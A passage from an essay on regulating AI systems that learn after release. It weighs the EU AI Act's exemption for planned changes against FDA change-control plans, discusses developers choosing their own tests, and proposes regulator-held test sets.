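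In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly postponed the problem. Her criticism is less persuasive when applied to learning alone, because Article 43(4) spares providers a new assessment for changes they planned. But the provision's wording is vague, so a cautious company could avoid using the exception and a less careful one might interpret it too broadly.

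The other major objection is that developers choose their own tests. Under an FDA plan, the developer proposes the targets, collects the test data, runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. The FDA reviews the plan beforehand but does not approve each update. When the developer next applies, the agency does not intend to re-examine whether updates made under the plan were adequate.

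FDA reviewers can, however, demand better tests or refuse to authorise the plan, and the maker must commit to its targets before seeing the results. These safeguards protect well against a maker that changes its tests to suit a weak model, but less well against harm that no test measures, a weakness they share with reference sets for spam filters. For example, if no test image came from a children's hospital, the results would provide little evidence about performance there.

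Monitoring after release can find some of these failures, though the maker usually does this monitoring too. The FDA expects makers to track safety and performance as they update a device, and *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting data drift.

The objection is stronger against the EU rules for listed uses. Independent bodies assess many medical devices, but among the listed uses they are currently involved only with biometric systems, such as facial recognition. A company that sells hiring software can therefore describe the software's future changes, assess them itself and rely on that assessment when the software learns. A regulator could reduce the reliance on companies' own assessments by keeping a test set that developers never see and running each update on it. The FDA's guidance does not call for such a test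 set, and leaves it to the maker to keep test data away from its own developers.
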